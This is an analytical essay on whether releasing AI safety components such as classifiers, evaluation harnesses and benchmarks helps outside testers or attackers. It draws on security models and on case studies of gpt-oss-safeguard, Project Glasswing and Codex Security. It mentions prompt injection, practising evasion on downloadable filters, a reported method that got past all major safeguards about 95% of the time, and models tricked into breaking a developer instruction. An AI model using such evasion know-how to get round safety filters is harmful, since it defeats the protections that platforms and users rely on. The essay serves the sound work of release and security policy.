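A competent programmer could have spotted the missing comparison in OpenSSL in an afternoon by reading the code, without collecting any data. A trained classifier has no such readable lines, so an outsider has to run it on new inputs and judge the results. This takes computing power and, more importantly, a good set of examples. If a classifier wrongly flags 6% of harmless messages in one dialect and 10% in another, an outsider needs about 720 harmless messages in each dialect to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. The outsider also needs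 someone who can confirm that the messages are harmless.

Outsiders can search for faults more efficiently when they have access to the weights. A classifier typically calculates a score and flags anything above a threshold, but a hosted service may return only the final decision. François and colleagues point out that some standard measures of accuracy require the scores. The scores also show where the classifier came close to the wrong answer, so an outsider knows where to look next. With the weights, researchers can also examine a model's internal activity. Gemma Scope, for example, is a published set of tools that break the activity of Google's Gemma 2 models into features people can try to interpret. François and colleagues expect such tools to help safety research in the long term.

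Recognising a fault is also harder, because people often disagree about what a safety component should do. Everyone agrees that a server shouldn't send its encryption keys to strangers, but if a classifier blocks a murder scene in a novel, one user will see a mistake and another will see appropriate caution, and the maintainer may have intended the result. If the developer has published a policy that allows violence in fiction, an outsider can show that the classifier violates it. Otherwise the report is just a difference of opinion. Test components often don't have this problem, since people can usually agree on whether the answer key to an arithmetic question is wrong.

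An outsider who recognises a fault does not necessarily report it. Raymond's contributors wanted the software to work, but someone looking for a way past a filter will want the gap to stay open. Ross Anderson addresses this problem with a model in which openness can help attackers and defenders equally. Honest users may also stay silent if they don't know where to send a report or can't show that a strange result is more than a one-off.

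Even with a good report, the maintainer may struggle to repair a trained model. In ordinary software, two programmers can often correct separate functions and the maintainer can combine their work, but two corrections to a classifier change the same parameters. Retraining it to stop false alarms in one dialect can alter its decisions in another, so the maintainer, who may already have many reports to handle, has to test the whole classifier again after each change. Raymond's claim that debugging can proceed in parallel still applies to finding faults in a model, but much less well to fixing them.

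Maintainers should also be careful with patches from outsiders. Meneely and colleagues (2013) traced 68 vulnerabilities in the Apache web server back to the changes that caused them. A change was twice as likely to contribute to a vulnerability if its author was new to that code. An outsider's description of a fault can therefore be more valuable than the patch that comes with it.

### The strongest reasons to expect a benefit

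Outsiders have the clearest advantage where the developer has no tests at all. In the earlier example, a component fails 10% of the time in an untested language. A native speaker who tries 30 ordinary messages has a 96% chance of seeing at least one failure, so one speaker is enough. In the earlier model, this person has a high q for the faults where the developer's q is close to zero.

The same applies to unfamiliar purposes. François and colleagues give the example of speech-to-text tools that doctors use to transcribe consultations. Researchers found that these tools had inserted racial commentary, violent language and imaginary treatments into the records. A developer who tests transcription on clear recordings of everyday speech could easily miss errors that matter a great deal in a hospital.

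Publication also lets outsiders check safety claims. If a developer announces that a filter catches 95% of harmful requests, outsiders with the filter and the test set can repeat the measurement, then try the filter on their own examples. This is useful even if they find no fault, because several groups with different data are less likely to all miss a fault than a single team that has written ten times as many tests. Developers might also exaggerate less if they know others can check their claims, though none of the studies above tested this.

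Finally, small organisations get tools they could not have built. A volunteer-run forum may be able to run a published classifier, but it is unlikely to have the money and labelled data to train one. The forum benefits from a decent classifier even if nobody reports a fault in it. Small organisations also have a reason to notice the classifier's mistakes, because they have to deal with the angry users. Most of these organisations will report symptoms and leave the diagnosis to others, which is roughly the division of labour Torvalds described.

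In November 2024, Mozilla and Columbia University brought together more than 45 researchers, engineers and policy specialists in San Francisco for the Columbia Convening on AI Openness and Safety. In the proceedings, François and colleagues report that developers who use open models often have to assemble their own safeguards, whereas most closed models come with some built in. Many of the available tools duplicate one another or do not work together, so safety work takes longer and costs more. New uses appear faster than developers can update their safeguards, and laws on personal harm and copyright add further requirements.

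The participants also identified gaps that a release could help to fill. There were too few safety benchmarks for languages other than English and for models that handle images or sound. Defences were weak against prompt injection, where someone hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads. The communities that AI harms most had few ways to help decide what counts as safe. A developer who releases a component in one of these areas is more likely to attract interested users than one who adds another English-language text filter.

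This is good evidence of demand, at least among people who already favour openness. The hosts and participants included organisations that publish open models and tools, such as Mozilla, Hugging Face, Meta and Mistral. They met to explore how openness could improve safety, and did not count faults that outsiders had found or compare open components with closed ones.

### The shortage of qualified testers

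The outsiders with the most relevant skills are already short of time and money. In July 2026, Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reported that some independent specialists who evaluate the most advanced models before release said they now got days for work that used to take weeks. Several groups often had to share one connection to a model, with a cap on requests, so they could not finish large tests before the launch. The tests were also becoming too expensive as they used more computing power.

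Lawrence Chan, formerly of the evaluation organisation METR, told Axios that these specialists have to stay on good terms with developers because the companies give access voluntarily. He thought this largely explained the short deadlines and limited access.

Publishing a component would remove some of these obstacles. An outsider with a downloaded copy has no deadline or request limit and needs nobody's permission to continue. But the outsider still has to pay for computing and find suitable test material, and that material can be very expensive in specialised fields. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, said that a client had asked for a harder cybersecurity test based on unpublished software vulnerabilities. To build it responsibly, his team would have had to buy them at $50,000 to $100,000 each, in competition with governments that want to use them. Cisco had a related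 problem with its own open source security models, and wrote a new internal benchmark because it had no better way to measure what the models could do.

Axios gives no figure for the number of qualified testers, and its examples come from the most advanced models, where the work is unusually hard. Checking a small classifier for false alarms in Swahili takes different skills, and far more people have them. But testing a component that guards against biological weapons or sophisticated hacking requires the same few experts who are already struggling to keep up. Publishing more such components will not create more experts, so each may get less attention.

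### When the argument holds

The many-readers argument is strongest when a component's users rely on it and understand its field. One example is an evaluation harness that dozens of research groups use. The groups can read the code and run it with few resources, and they compare scores, so they have a reasonable chance of noticing a wrong one. They also have a motive to report the problem because it affects their own results.

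The argument is much weaker for a classifier that looks for dangerous chemistry. Few people can judge its decisions, the test material is hazardous, and people who find a gap by accident may not recognize it. The developer will probably learn more by paying a few chemists to test this sort of component privately, whether or not it also publishes the classifier.

Many components fall between these two, and the developer can find out a good deal before release about whether outsiders will find the faults. It can list the outside groups likely to examine the component, what they know that its own staff don't, and whether they have the necessary computing power and test data. It can ask one of these groups to try a draft of the release and see whether they can tell a fault from intended behaviour. It can also plant a small, harmless fault in the draft and see whether the group reports it correctly.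 If the developer can't name anyone who would look, it should either budget for paid reviewers or assume that outsiders will find few faults beyond those that users run into by accident. The developer also needs someone with the time and authority to fix what outsiders find.

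## Deciding on release: will it help attackers or mislead adopters?

Access that helps an honest outsider find a fault in a component also helps an attacker. A release can also do harm without an attacker if adopters trust the component beyond what its developer tested, or if a whole industry adopts one company's idea of safety.

### The dispute over OpenAI's open classifiers

In late October 2025, OpenAI published gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of downloadable classifiers that check messages against a policy the adopter writes. In *OpenAI’s new safety tools*, published in Fortune a week later, Nolan (2025) reported what several specialists thought of the decision to release them.

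David Krueger, who works on AI safety at the research institute Mila, warned that the release would help attackers as well as defenders, because it makes it easier to develop ways around these classifiers and similar safeguards. Someone probing a hosted filter has to send every attempt to the developer, who may notice and close the account, while someone with a copy can experiment in private for as long as they like. Security researchers have also found that attacks developed on open models sometimes work on closed ones, so a release could weaken products whose developers published nothing.

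Vasilios Mavroudis of the Alan Turing Institute accepted that release might cause some problems in the short term, but he expected shared defences to become hard to circumvent in the long term. He thought OpenAI probably saw little risk to its own models, which have other safeguards and staff who keep testing them. Robert Trager of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative argued that determined attackers will succeed anyway. His group had recently stumbled on a method that got past the safeguards of all the major developers about 95% of the time. He still thought open classifiers were useful against less determined people.

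Mavroudis's reply holds only if defenders use what they learn to build a better classifier and adopters install it. Trager's reply applies to attackers who need no help, but not to those who would fail alone and succeed with a copy of the classifier to practise on. Nolan's article has no figures on how many such people there are, or on how much the release improved anyone's chances.

### Anderson's model

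Ross Anderson, a security researcher at Cambridge, argued in *Security in Open versus Closed Systems* (2002) that openness helps attackers and defenders equally under ideal conditions.

Suppose that a program has many faults, and that fault i causes failures at a rate Eᵢ. The chance that it stays undetected through t hours of testing is e^(−Eᵢt), so testers find the frequent faults early and the rare ones late. Adding up the failure rates of the faults that remain gives

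E = Σ Eᵢe^(−Eᵢt) ≈ K/t

where K depends on the quality of the original code. Doubling the testing time roughly halves the failure rate. For an attacker with the same access as the testers, K/t is also the rate at which they find a usable fault.

Now suppose the developer hides the code, and every fault takes λ times as long to find. (Anderson cites an estimate of 3 to 5 for mature systems.) This slows the attacker by a factor of λ. But if the honest testers also had to work without the code, their t hours were worth only t/λ hours of open testing, and they left more faults behind. The attacker's rate of success is then

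(1/λ) × K/(t/λ) = K/t

and λ cancels out. If K is 1 and testers have spent 10,000 hours, an attacker needs about 10,000 hours to find a fault whether the code is open or closed.

The cancellation holds only if hiding the code slows defenders as much as attackers, but a developer's own staff can always read it. Suppose staff test for *a* hours with the code and outsiders test for *b* hours without it. Anderson's formula, extended to this case, gives an attacker's rate of K/(λ*a* + *b*) if the code is closed and K/(*a* + *b*) if it is open. In this model, release makes the attacker's job harder only if it brings in more than (λ − 1)*a* extra hours of outside testing. With λ at 5 and 1,000 hours of internal testing, outsiders would have to add more than 4,000 hours.

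Anderson thought that outside testing would soon far exceed internal testing, since a large commercial product might have dozens of internal testers and tens of thousands of outside ones. That seems plausible for an operating system, but few safety classifiers have that many outside testers.

### What breaks the symmetry

Anderson claimed that open and closed systems are equally secure under ideal conditions, not in practice. A later version of the argument, *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)*, lists the assumptions: there are enough faults for statistics to work, the faults are independent and similar, people find them at random, and somebody fixes each one immediately. He wanted readers to look for places where these assumptions fail.

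Fixes are rarely immediate. According to one study Anderson cites, IBM fixed faults in its mainframe software the eighth time customers reported them. Customers also put off updates, because an update can break something they rely on. Most network attacks at the time used faults that already had a patch. Rescorla's objection to disclosure is that if a program has so many faults that removing one barely improves it, announcing the fault does little for people who install the patch and exposes everyone who hasn't installed it yet.

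Attackers also need less effort than defenders. Anderson imagines a system with a million faults, each causing a failure once in a billion hours on average. Together they cause a failure about every 1,000 hours, so an attacker finds a fault to exploit after roughly that long. A defender who spends a million hours will find only about 1,000 of the million faults, so there is a 0.1% chance that the attacker's fault is among them. Volunteers may not spend even that much time on the dull parts of a program, while a hostile government can pay people to do so.

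Sometimes a system has too many related faults to patch. Banks had used special processors to protect cash-machine PINs for about 20 years, and few people outside the industry had examined them. After researchers published the first attacks in late 2000, others quickly found many more, and within a few years Anderson considered the technology largely ineffective. Secrecy had protected the processors for a long time, but it had also let banks install a flawed design worldwide.

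Other departures from the ideal favour openness. Programmers may write better code when they know strangers will read it, which lowers K. Companies often keep quiet about faults until publicity forces them to act. Anderson's group once gave a vendor nine months' notice before publishing an attack, and the vendor spent that time arguing about which department was to blame.

Park and Park (2026), in *The False Allure of "Security by Obscurity"*, also model how people choose which systems to search for faults. In their model, attackers and good-faith hackers are equally skilled, but attackers generally gain more from a fault because they can sell or exploit it. Examining a closed system takes more effort than examining an open one, so mostly people who expect a large reward will do it. Park and Park prove that this makes attackers more likely to find faults first in closed systems than in open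 ones, provided that enough hackers take part.

Park and Park consider this condition realistic. If an average of five people examine a system, the chance that nobody does is below 0.7%. For a little-known component that attracts half a person on average, it can be as high as 61%. The proof also assumes that at least some good-faith hackers can examine the open system at no cost. Park and Park believe that open systems remain safer without this assumption, but their result does not automatically extend that far. The assumption fits source code better than a trained classifier, which nobody can test properly without examples and computing power.

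### Why AI may differ from software

In 2019 OpenAI delayed releasing the largest versions of GPT-2, a model that wrote fairly convincing text, because it feared misuse. Critics replied with arguments from computer security, for example that attackers would build their own model anyway and that secrecy doesn't work. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) examined whether those arguments apply to AI.

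They think disclosing a software vulnerability usually helps defenders because programmers can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the fault completely, and computers install it automatically. Defenders gain much less when no such fix exists. In 2003, for example, a researcher published a weakness in master-key locks, and the only complete remedy was to replace the locks building by building.

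Misuse of AI often exploits ordinary social habits, which are even harder to replace. Shevlane and Dafoe describe criminals who used synthetic speech to imitate a chief executive's voice on the phone. People recognise each other by voice, and no software update will change that. A program that detects synthetic speech might help, but somebody would have to run it on private calls and deal with its false alarms.

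Knowledge of a detector can also help someone produce material that it misses. The team behind Grover, a model that generated fake news articles, found that the articles its detector had let through were harder to detect afterwards, unless the detector trained on many new examples. Shevlane and Dafoe give this as one reason against making detection systems freely available, and it applies directly to safety classifiers.

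They also say that the people who gain most from a publication have enough skill to use the knowledge but not enough to discover it. Trager's reply leaves this group out. Different materials help different people within it. Weights matter most to people who could not afford to train a model, for example, and ready-made code to those with less technical skill.

Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publication makes misuse worse in a significant fraction of AI cases, and more often than in computer security. They considered only deliberate misuse and left out other benefits of openness. Their argument is strong for a classifier that keeps dangerous answers from malicious users, but weak for an evaluation harness or a loss function, where the usual danger is an honest mistake that a programmer can patch.

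### What a release adds to existing risk

An attacker may already have most of what a release would provide. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) therefore ask how much risk an open model adds compared with closed models or older technology, which they call marginal risk. If Trager's 95% success rate held for every attacker, for instance, publishing a safeguard could raise that rate by at most five percentage points.

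The test has six steps. The assessor names the threat and the people behind it, describes the risk that exists without the release, and lists the existing defences. The assessor then looks for evidence that the release adds risk, considers how easily new defences could counter it, and states the assumptions and remaining uncertainties. Kapoor and colleagues applied these steps to seven earlier studies of misuse and found six of the analyses incomplete. They also warn against treating a closed release as safe by default, since its safeguards can fail too.

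For a classifier, the assessor could compare how often skilled testers get past it when they have hosted access and when they have a downloaded copy. The difference will probably be largest when the developer uses the same classifier to protect its own product, because an attacker can then practise on an exact copy of the target.

Shevlane and Dafoe argue that a developer should disregard whether other people have published similar work or soon will, and ask instead what decision it would want the whole field to make. Ten developers could each truthfully call their release a small addition, even though the ten releases together change a great deal. Their argument is convincing when a developer merely predicts that a competitor will publish, since the competitor may be making the same prediction. It is less convincing when an equivalent component is already available, because withholding another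 copy protects nobody.

The marginal-risk test doesn't settle the release decision, as Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge, because it leaves out the benefits and covers only threats someone has thought of. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) notes that most evaluations still don't make the systematic comparison with existing alternatives that the test requires. It adds that a comparison on release day cannot show how much harm will follow, since people modify models later, and it recommends setting explicit triggers for a new evaluation.

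### When AI systems search the code

In 2024, Kapoor and colleagues assessed how much open models add to several risks, including automated vulnerability search. They rated the added risk from vulnerability search as low because they knew of no attacker who had successfully used an open model for it. They assumed that defenders would continue to have better tools and would invest in using them.

Searching for vulnerabilities takes far less work than it did then. In April 2026 Anthropic gave about 50 organisations restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that is unusually good at finding vulnerabilities. It also used the model to scan more than 1,000 open source projects. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from May, reports that the model flagged 23,019 possible vulnerabilities and rated 6,202 of them as high or critical severity. Reviewers, mostly from six outside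 security firms, checked 1,752 of those 6,202 and confirmed that 90.6% were real and 62.4% were of high or critical severity.

One flaw was in wolfSSL, a cryptography library on billions of devices, and would have let an attacker convincingly fake a bank's website. OpenSSL got much more attention after Heartbleed, but Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (2026) reports that an AI agent from the security company Aisle still found three security flaws in it.

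Maintainers could not keep up with Anthropic's reports. By late May, the company had reported about 530 serious vulnerabilities, and maintainers had patched 75. Some maintainers, already dealing with a flood of poor machine-written reports, asked the company to slow down. Openwall (2026) quoted Anthropic's dashboard as listing 1,596 reports to 281 projects and 97 known patches across all severity levels.

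Anthropic pointed out that maintainers normally get 90 days before disclosure and that it had probably missed some unannounced patches. But about five months into the project, the security company VulnCheck counted only 202 fixes. By then, the 90 days had passed for all 1,596 reports made up to late May. Even if all 202 fixes were for those reports, only about 13% of the reports had a known fix.

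These figures come largely from a company that sells the technology. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, found something "fishy" about the data and criticised Anthropic for withholding details. OpenUK warns that vendors' vulnerability counts are mostly self-reported and hard to compare, but neither this warning nor Schneier's criticism makes the shortage of fixes look smaller.

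Organisations with paid staff did much better. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox while testing the model, so fixes to open source code do not have to depend on volunteers. Businesses using another Anthropic tool on their own code patched more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks.

At least one company, the scheduling-software maker Cal.com, has responded by closing its code after five years as open source. In *Cal.com is going closed source. Here's why* (April 2026), Pumfleet wrote that AI can now scan an open codebase systematically, and compared openness to "giving attackers the blueprints to the vault". The company still publishes a separate version for hobbyists. FOSS Force (2026) noted that companies leaving open source usually choose a licence that still lets people read the code, whereas Cal.com wanted to hide it from AI. Pumfleet would open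 the code again if conditions changed, according to Slashdot's *Cal.com Is Going Closed Source Because of AI* (2026).

Under the extended version of Anderson's formula, closing its source makes sense for Cal.com if the company scans its own code thoroughly and outsiders were contributing little. Park and Park's model supports the opposite conclusion, because the hackers who remain interested in a closed product are more likely to be hostile. Pumfleet gives no figures on attacks before or after the change, so although the case shows that the company was worried, it doesn't show that closing worked.

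Making faults easier to find does not by itself favour either side of Anderson's balance, because it helps both attackers and defenders. But Anderson assumes that every fault is fixed immediately, and attackers can gain when that doesn't happen. If a project receives 100 valid reports a week and can fix 60, it will have more than 2,000 known, unfixed faults after a year, and an attacker with a similar tool can find many of them. The mathematical models in *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation* (2026) and *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026) both support the general conclusion that faster discovery is not enough unless repairs speed up too.

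The remaining faults may also be the worse ones. Sistany (2026), in *After Cheap Discovery*, argues that teams make the easier repairs first and leave flaws in the basic design, which are often more valuable to attackers. Once a patch is written, organisations still have to apply it. Sistany cites Verizon figures showing that in 2025 organisations fully fixed 26% of the vulnerabilities that attackers were known to be using, down from 38% the year before, and that the median time to do so rose from 32 days to 43.

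For ordinary code, attackers currently seem to gain when volunteers maintain it and users update slowly, and defenders when a paid team can fix it quickly. Restricted access to the best models gives defenders a head start, and in June Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more partners. But Anthropic expected comparable models to be widely available soon. Before publishing code, a developer can use the same kind of model to find flaws and fix them in private.

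None of these figures are about trained classifiers. An AI system can generate test messages for a classifier just as it can read code, but when the classifier misses one, the maintainer has no single faulty line to correct. If the AI system finds thousands of misses, repairs could fall further behind than they do for ordinary software.

### When adopters trust a safeguard too much

Some experts in Nolan's article worried that the open classifiers would give companies a false sense of security, because attackers could study them. Even when nobody is attacking, adopters can trust a classifier too much if they use it on languages or kinds of text that its developer never tested.

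Kapoor and colleagues say that open releases make this mistake more likely because nobody has settled how the developer and the adopter should divide responsibility for safety. Buyers of a closed model usually expect its developer to have made it safe, but with an open model, each side can assume that the other did the testing. Kapoor and colleagues do not measure how often this happens.

Trusting a working filter too much can cancel its benefit. Suppose a forum gets 1,000 harmful posts a month and its moderators catch 80%, so it misses 200. If it installs a filter that catches 500 of the 1,000, then cuts its moderating staff so far that they catch only half of the rest, it will miss 250.

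The usual reply is that many adopters, such as small forums, have no moderators to cut and can try a published classifier on their own messages before relying on it. Kapoor and colleagues recommend that developers state which safety measures they have taken and which they leave to adopters. They also recommend that adopters find out how well those measures work.

Even an accurate test result can go out of date. Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying product security, allows a certified product to have known faults if exploiting them would take more time and expertise than the certificate covers. Sistany points out that certifiers review these judgements when the product changes or the certificate expires, not when attacks become easier. Adopters of a published classifier have the same problem if they rely on a test done two years ago against the attackers of that time.

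### One company's idea of safety

John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, raised a different objection in remarks to VentureBeat that Nolan quotes. He argued that any safety standard reflects the values and priorities of the organisation that wrote it. If the whole industry adopts OpenAI's standards, one view of safety could become permanent before anyone has worked out what different sectors need.

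Kapoor and colleagues, writing about open models in general, argue that adopters can change what an open model may do, whereas the developer of a closed model decides this alone. OpenAI's classifiers are even easier to change, since adopters can rewrite the policy without retraining.

This answers only part of the objection. A policy might ban "graphic violence", but the classifier's training largely determines whether a war photograph or a description of surgery counts. An adopter with few staff may also copy an example policy and never revise it. Thickstun's worry is therefore most serious when a free classifier has no good competitors. A developer can reduce the problem by supporting other groups that want to build their own.

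Systems that use the same component also share its faults. Kapoor and colleagues cite Meltdown and Spectre, two attacks that caused security problems worldwide because so many computers relied on similar processors. If two independent filters each miss 10% of harmful messages, a harmful message has a 1% chance of passing both. If both filters come from the same model and miss the same messages, the chance is still 10%. Popular closed classifiers create this problem too, but a free download can spread further, and its developer can't correct every copy.

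### A decision table

The table applies these arguments to common types of component. The last column is a starting point, and developers should depart from it when they know more about their own component, such as who has already offered to test it.

| Component | Who could exploit access | How fast a fix can work | Who gains most | Starting point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General content classifier that the developer does not use in its own products | People who want to post banned material | Slowly, since the maintainer must retrain and retest it and adopters must update | Small platforms that cannot train their own | Publish, with the tested scope |
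| Classifier that protects the developer's own product | Anyone trying to get past that product's filter | Fairly fast in the product, slowly in other copies | Attackers, unless many outsiders will test it | Give access to selected testers first |
| Classifier for dangerous specialist knowledge | A few people who could do great harm | Slowly, and perhaps never completely | Attackers, because few honest outsiders can judge it | Keep private and pay experts to test it |
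| Training code or loss function | Few people directly | Quickly in the code, but existing models need retraining | Anyone who trains models with it | Publish |
| Ranking formula | Spammers and others who want more attention | Quickly on the developer's own service | Researchers and users, but also spammers | Publish if the ranking still works when people know the formula |
| Evaluation harness | Developers who want a flattering score | Quickly, though old scores need recalculating | Everyone who relies on the scores | Publish |
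| Benchmark questions and answers | Developers who train on the answers | Quickly for a wrong answer, never for a leaked one | Researchers who can check the answers | Publish some and keep the rest private |
| Auditing tool | Developers who want to hide a problem from it | Quickly for a coding mistake, slowly for a weak method | Auditors and small developers | Publish, but keep some test cases private |

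## Choosing what to publish and what to supply with it

Publishing a component can mean anything from posting a page of test results to releasing the model with all its training data. The more a developer releases, the more kinds of fault outsiders can find, reproduce and repair. Outsiders also need support that a licence doesn't provide, for example working instructions and an address for reporting faults.

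### Five levels of release

If a developer publishes only its test results, outsiders cannot run the component, but they can see what the tests left out. If the results include counts for each language, a reader can apply the rule of three to each one. A reader cannot tell from "98% accurate" alone how well the component works in a particular language, such as Hausa.

Outsiders can try their own inputs with either hosted access or the weights. If they find a fault in a hosted service, they can only work around it, but with the weights they can retrain their own copy.

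Some apparent faults in a model come from the code around it, for example when that code cuts off long messages before they reach the model. Outsiders who have this code as well as the weights can tell which of them is at fault and correct the code. If the release includes the training code, they can also find mistakes such as a wrong loss function.

With the training data and tests too, outsiders can find mislabelled examples, correct them, retrain the model and check that nothing else broke.

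| What the developer publishes | Faults outsiders can find | Can they reproduce them? | Can they repair them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results only | Untested groups, inconsistent figures, claims that the figures don't support | Only errors of arithmetic or reporting | No |
| Hosted access | Misses, false alarms and unstable answers | Yes, until the service changes | No, but they can sometimes work around them |
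| Weights | The same, plus faults that depend on settings or hardware | Yes, with the same files and settings | In their own copy, by retraining |
| Weights and code | The same, plus mistakes in preparing inputs, running the model or training it | Yes, including mistakes in the code | Yes for the code, partly for the model |
| Everything, including training data and tests | The same, plus wrong labels, missing groups and gaps in the developer's tests | Yes, back to the cause if they can afford to retrain | Yes, and they can check the repair |

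A developer can mix these levels. For instance, it could host a classifier but publish the test messages, their labels and the scoring code. Outsiders could then find wrong labels and untested groups, and attackers would have no private copy of the classifier to practise on.

### How gpt-oss-safeguard works

gpt-oss-safeguard, the pair of classifiers that OpenAI released in October 2025, is a release of weights with a few extras. A traditional safety classifier learns from thousands of examples that people have labelled under some policy, but it never sees the policy itself. If the policy changes, the developer has to relabel examples and retrain. gpt-oss-safeguard instead reads the policy each time it checks a message, so an adopter can change the rules by editing a text file.

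OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard*, which it wrote with the nonprofit ROOST (Robust Open Online Safety Tools), recommends a policy with four parts: instructions, definitions, criteria for what breaks the rules, and short borderline examples. The adopter's software sends this policy to the model as a system message and the content to check as a user message. The model reasons about how the rules apply, then answers in the form the policy specifies, such as a 1 for a violation, or a rule number with a short explanation.

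Early tests suggested that policies work best at 400 to 600 tokens (words or pieces of words), though the model can handle about 10,000. Checking several policies at once makes the model slightly less accurate.

A wrong answer can therefore have at least three causes. The policy may be unclear, the software may have sent it in the wrong format, or the model may have misapplied a clear rule. An outsider can test for the first two by rewording the policy and checking the format, and can fix both without OpenAI's help. If the error persists across several clear wordings, the problem is probably in the weights. The outsider can retrain their own copy, but only OpenAI can change the official one.

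### What OpenAI released and what it kept

OpenAI published two sizes of the model, with 117 billion and 21 billion parameters. The larger one fits on a single H100, a processor that data centres use for AI. Both have the Apache 2.0 licence, which allows anyone to use, change and redistribute them, including commercially. OpenAI also supplied a sample policy with a "golden set" of examples.

Before the release, OpenAI tested the models with specialists at SafetyKit, ROOST, Tomoro and Discord. This was still internal testing because OpenAI arranged it, and some of the testers already had ties to the company. According to Maginative's *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly*, OpenAI, Google, Discord and Roblox had founded ROOST that February with $27 million.

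OpenAI kept private Safety Reasoner, the internal tool that gpt-oss-safeguard imitates. OpenAI explained that it had trained the tool by rewarding it for matching the judgements of human experts, but did not release the experts' labels, the training code, its main test set or its full internal policies.

These omissions make the published results hard to interpret. In OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025), the main test gives the model several policies at once and counts an answer as correct only if it is right on every policy. The larger model scored 46.3% and the smaller one 43.6%, compared with 52.2% for Safety Reasoner. OpenAI does not give the number of policies. If errors were independent, 46.3% would mean about 68% accuracy on each policy with two policies, or about 93% with ten. An adopter who plans to use one policy would want to know which figure is closer.

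OpenAI also used two public datasets, where the gap between the larger model and Safety Reasoner almost disappeared. On ToxicChat, a collection of messages to a chatbot, the larger model had an F1 score (which combines misses and false alarms) of 79.3%, compared with 81.3% for Safety Reasoner. On OpenAI's own 2022 moderation data, the larger model scored 82.9% and Safety Reasoner 82.8%. OpenAI used its internal policies for the 2022 data and a prompt adapted from those policies for ToxicChat, so outsiders who have the messages but not those instructions can't repeat the measurements exactly.

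They can still make their own measurements, as Faulkner and colleagues did with only the weights.

### The limits in the technical report

OpenAI acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can outperform gpt-oss-safeguard, and that gpt-oss-safeguard is slow and expensive to run on every message. For its own products, OpenAI uses small, fast classifiers to choose which content Safety Reasoner should examine.

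Other results leave gaps that an outsider could fill. OpenAI tested the models in 14 languages, but only on general knowledge questions. At its highest reasoning setting, the larger model got 85.3% right in Spanish and 60.2% in Yoruba. OpenAI notes that this test doesn't directly measure how well the models classify content, so adopters still don't know how many Yoruba messages the models would misjudge.

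Another test checked whether the models would obey a developer's instruction to avoid a phrase when a user tried to trick them into using it. The larger model succeeded 78.9% of the time and the smaller one 43.9%. The ordinary gpt-oss models they came from scored 90.9% and 66.1%, and OpenAI does not know why the new models do worse. (The column with the smaller model's results carries the larger model's name, apparently by mistake. Readers can find this sort of fault from the results alone.)

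OpenAI considers this weakness less important because it does not recommend the models for chat. But the person who wrote the message under review may be hostile, and the classifier has to follow the adopter's policy whatever that message contains. Adopters should therefore test whether it does so in their own setup before relying on the model.

The models also output their reasoning, which can help an outsider find the rule that a model misread. OpenAI warns that this reasoning can include invented material, such as rules that are not in the policy, so the outsider should confirm any suspected cause of an error by changing the policy and running the message again.

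### The ROOST Model Community and the teen-safety policies

OpenAI chose ROOST as its release partner, and the two worked together for months to find out what adopters needed, test the models and write documentation. On the day of the release, ROOST opened the ROOST Model Community, a public GitHub repository where people who work on online safety can share test results and send feedback to model developers.

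Chang, Jernite and Shen's *Open Collaboration in Action* describes a one-day event that ROOST, Hugging Face and OpenAI held in San Francisco in December 2025 for 75 people from companies, universities and nonprofits. One team tested policies in languages other than English for use in humanitarian aid, which is close to the gap in OpenAI's language tests. Another gave the model controversial statements without a policy to see which it would call "good". This test could show whether the model has preferences of its own, which is relevant to Thickstun's worry about a single company's idea of safety.

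These projects suggest that outsiders will look where a developer hasn't. It is harder to show that their work changed the model. OpenAI promises on its *gpt-oss-safeguard-120b* page to use feedback in future releases, but in August 2026 the page listed no newer version. Chang and colleagues also mention no resulting change to the model in their account of the event.

The model may also have had fairly little exposure. Chang and colleagues reported more than 40,000 downloads a month in December, compared with 90.5 million for a popular classifier of sexual images. In August the larger model's page showed 5,595 downloads in the previous month, though the December figure may include both model sizes. Downloads are a poor measure of use, since a server can download a model once and check millions of messages.

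OpenAI added to the release in March 2026 by publishing policies for protecting teenagers. They cover graphic violence, graphic sexual content, harmful body ideals, dangerous challenges, romantic or violent roleplay, and age-restricted goods. OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) credits two outside organisations, Common Sense Media and everyone.ai, with helping to decide what the policies should cover and to refine difficult cases. Everyone.ai also wrote its own policy on chatbots that encourage exclusivity and overreliance.

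OpenAI supplies a set of test examples with each of the teen-safety policies. An adopter can reword a rule and rerun the examples to see whether the change broke anything that used to work. Outsiders can also cite the policies in a report as a published standard. For example, the policy on dangerous activities allows a news summary about injuries from viral challenges. But the policies do not include all of OpenAI's internal rules, and an outsider cannot use them to judge how well ChatGPT enforces those rules.

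### Codex Security: open code around a hosted model

In July 2026 OpenAI released only part of Codex Security, an AI tool that searches code for vulnerabilities, tries to confirm them and proposes fixes. OpenAI published the command-line program under the Apache 2.0 licence but kept the model behind it on its own servers. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI open-sources Codex Security, but gates the scanner* that only approved customers could use the scanner at launch. Mitch Ashley, an analyst at the Futurum Group, called this "distribution, not openness" in *OpenAI Open Sources Codex Security CLI for the Merge Path*.

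Ashley is right about the model, but the published code includes more than the connection to OpenAI's servers. Trilogy AI's *OpenAI Open-Sourced the Codex Security CLI* points out that the package also contains the model's scanning instructions and the rules for recording its findings. Users can edit these instructions and run their own version. If the instructions leave out a certain type of flaw, an outsider can notice and add it.

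By mid-August, the program could also send its requests to some models from other companies, according to the package documentation in Socket's *@openai/codex-security*. Outsiders can therefore compare models to help locate a fault. If several models miss the same flaw under the same instructions, the instructions are worth checking, though the models may share a weakness. If only OpenAI's model misses the flaw, that model is the more likely cause, and only OpenAI can retrain it.

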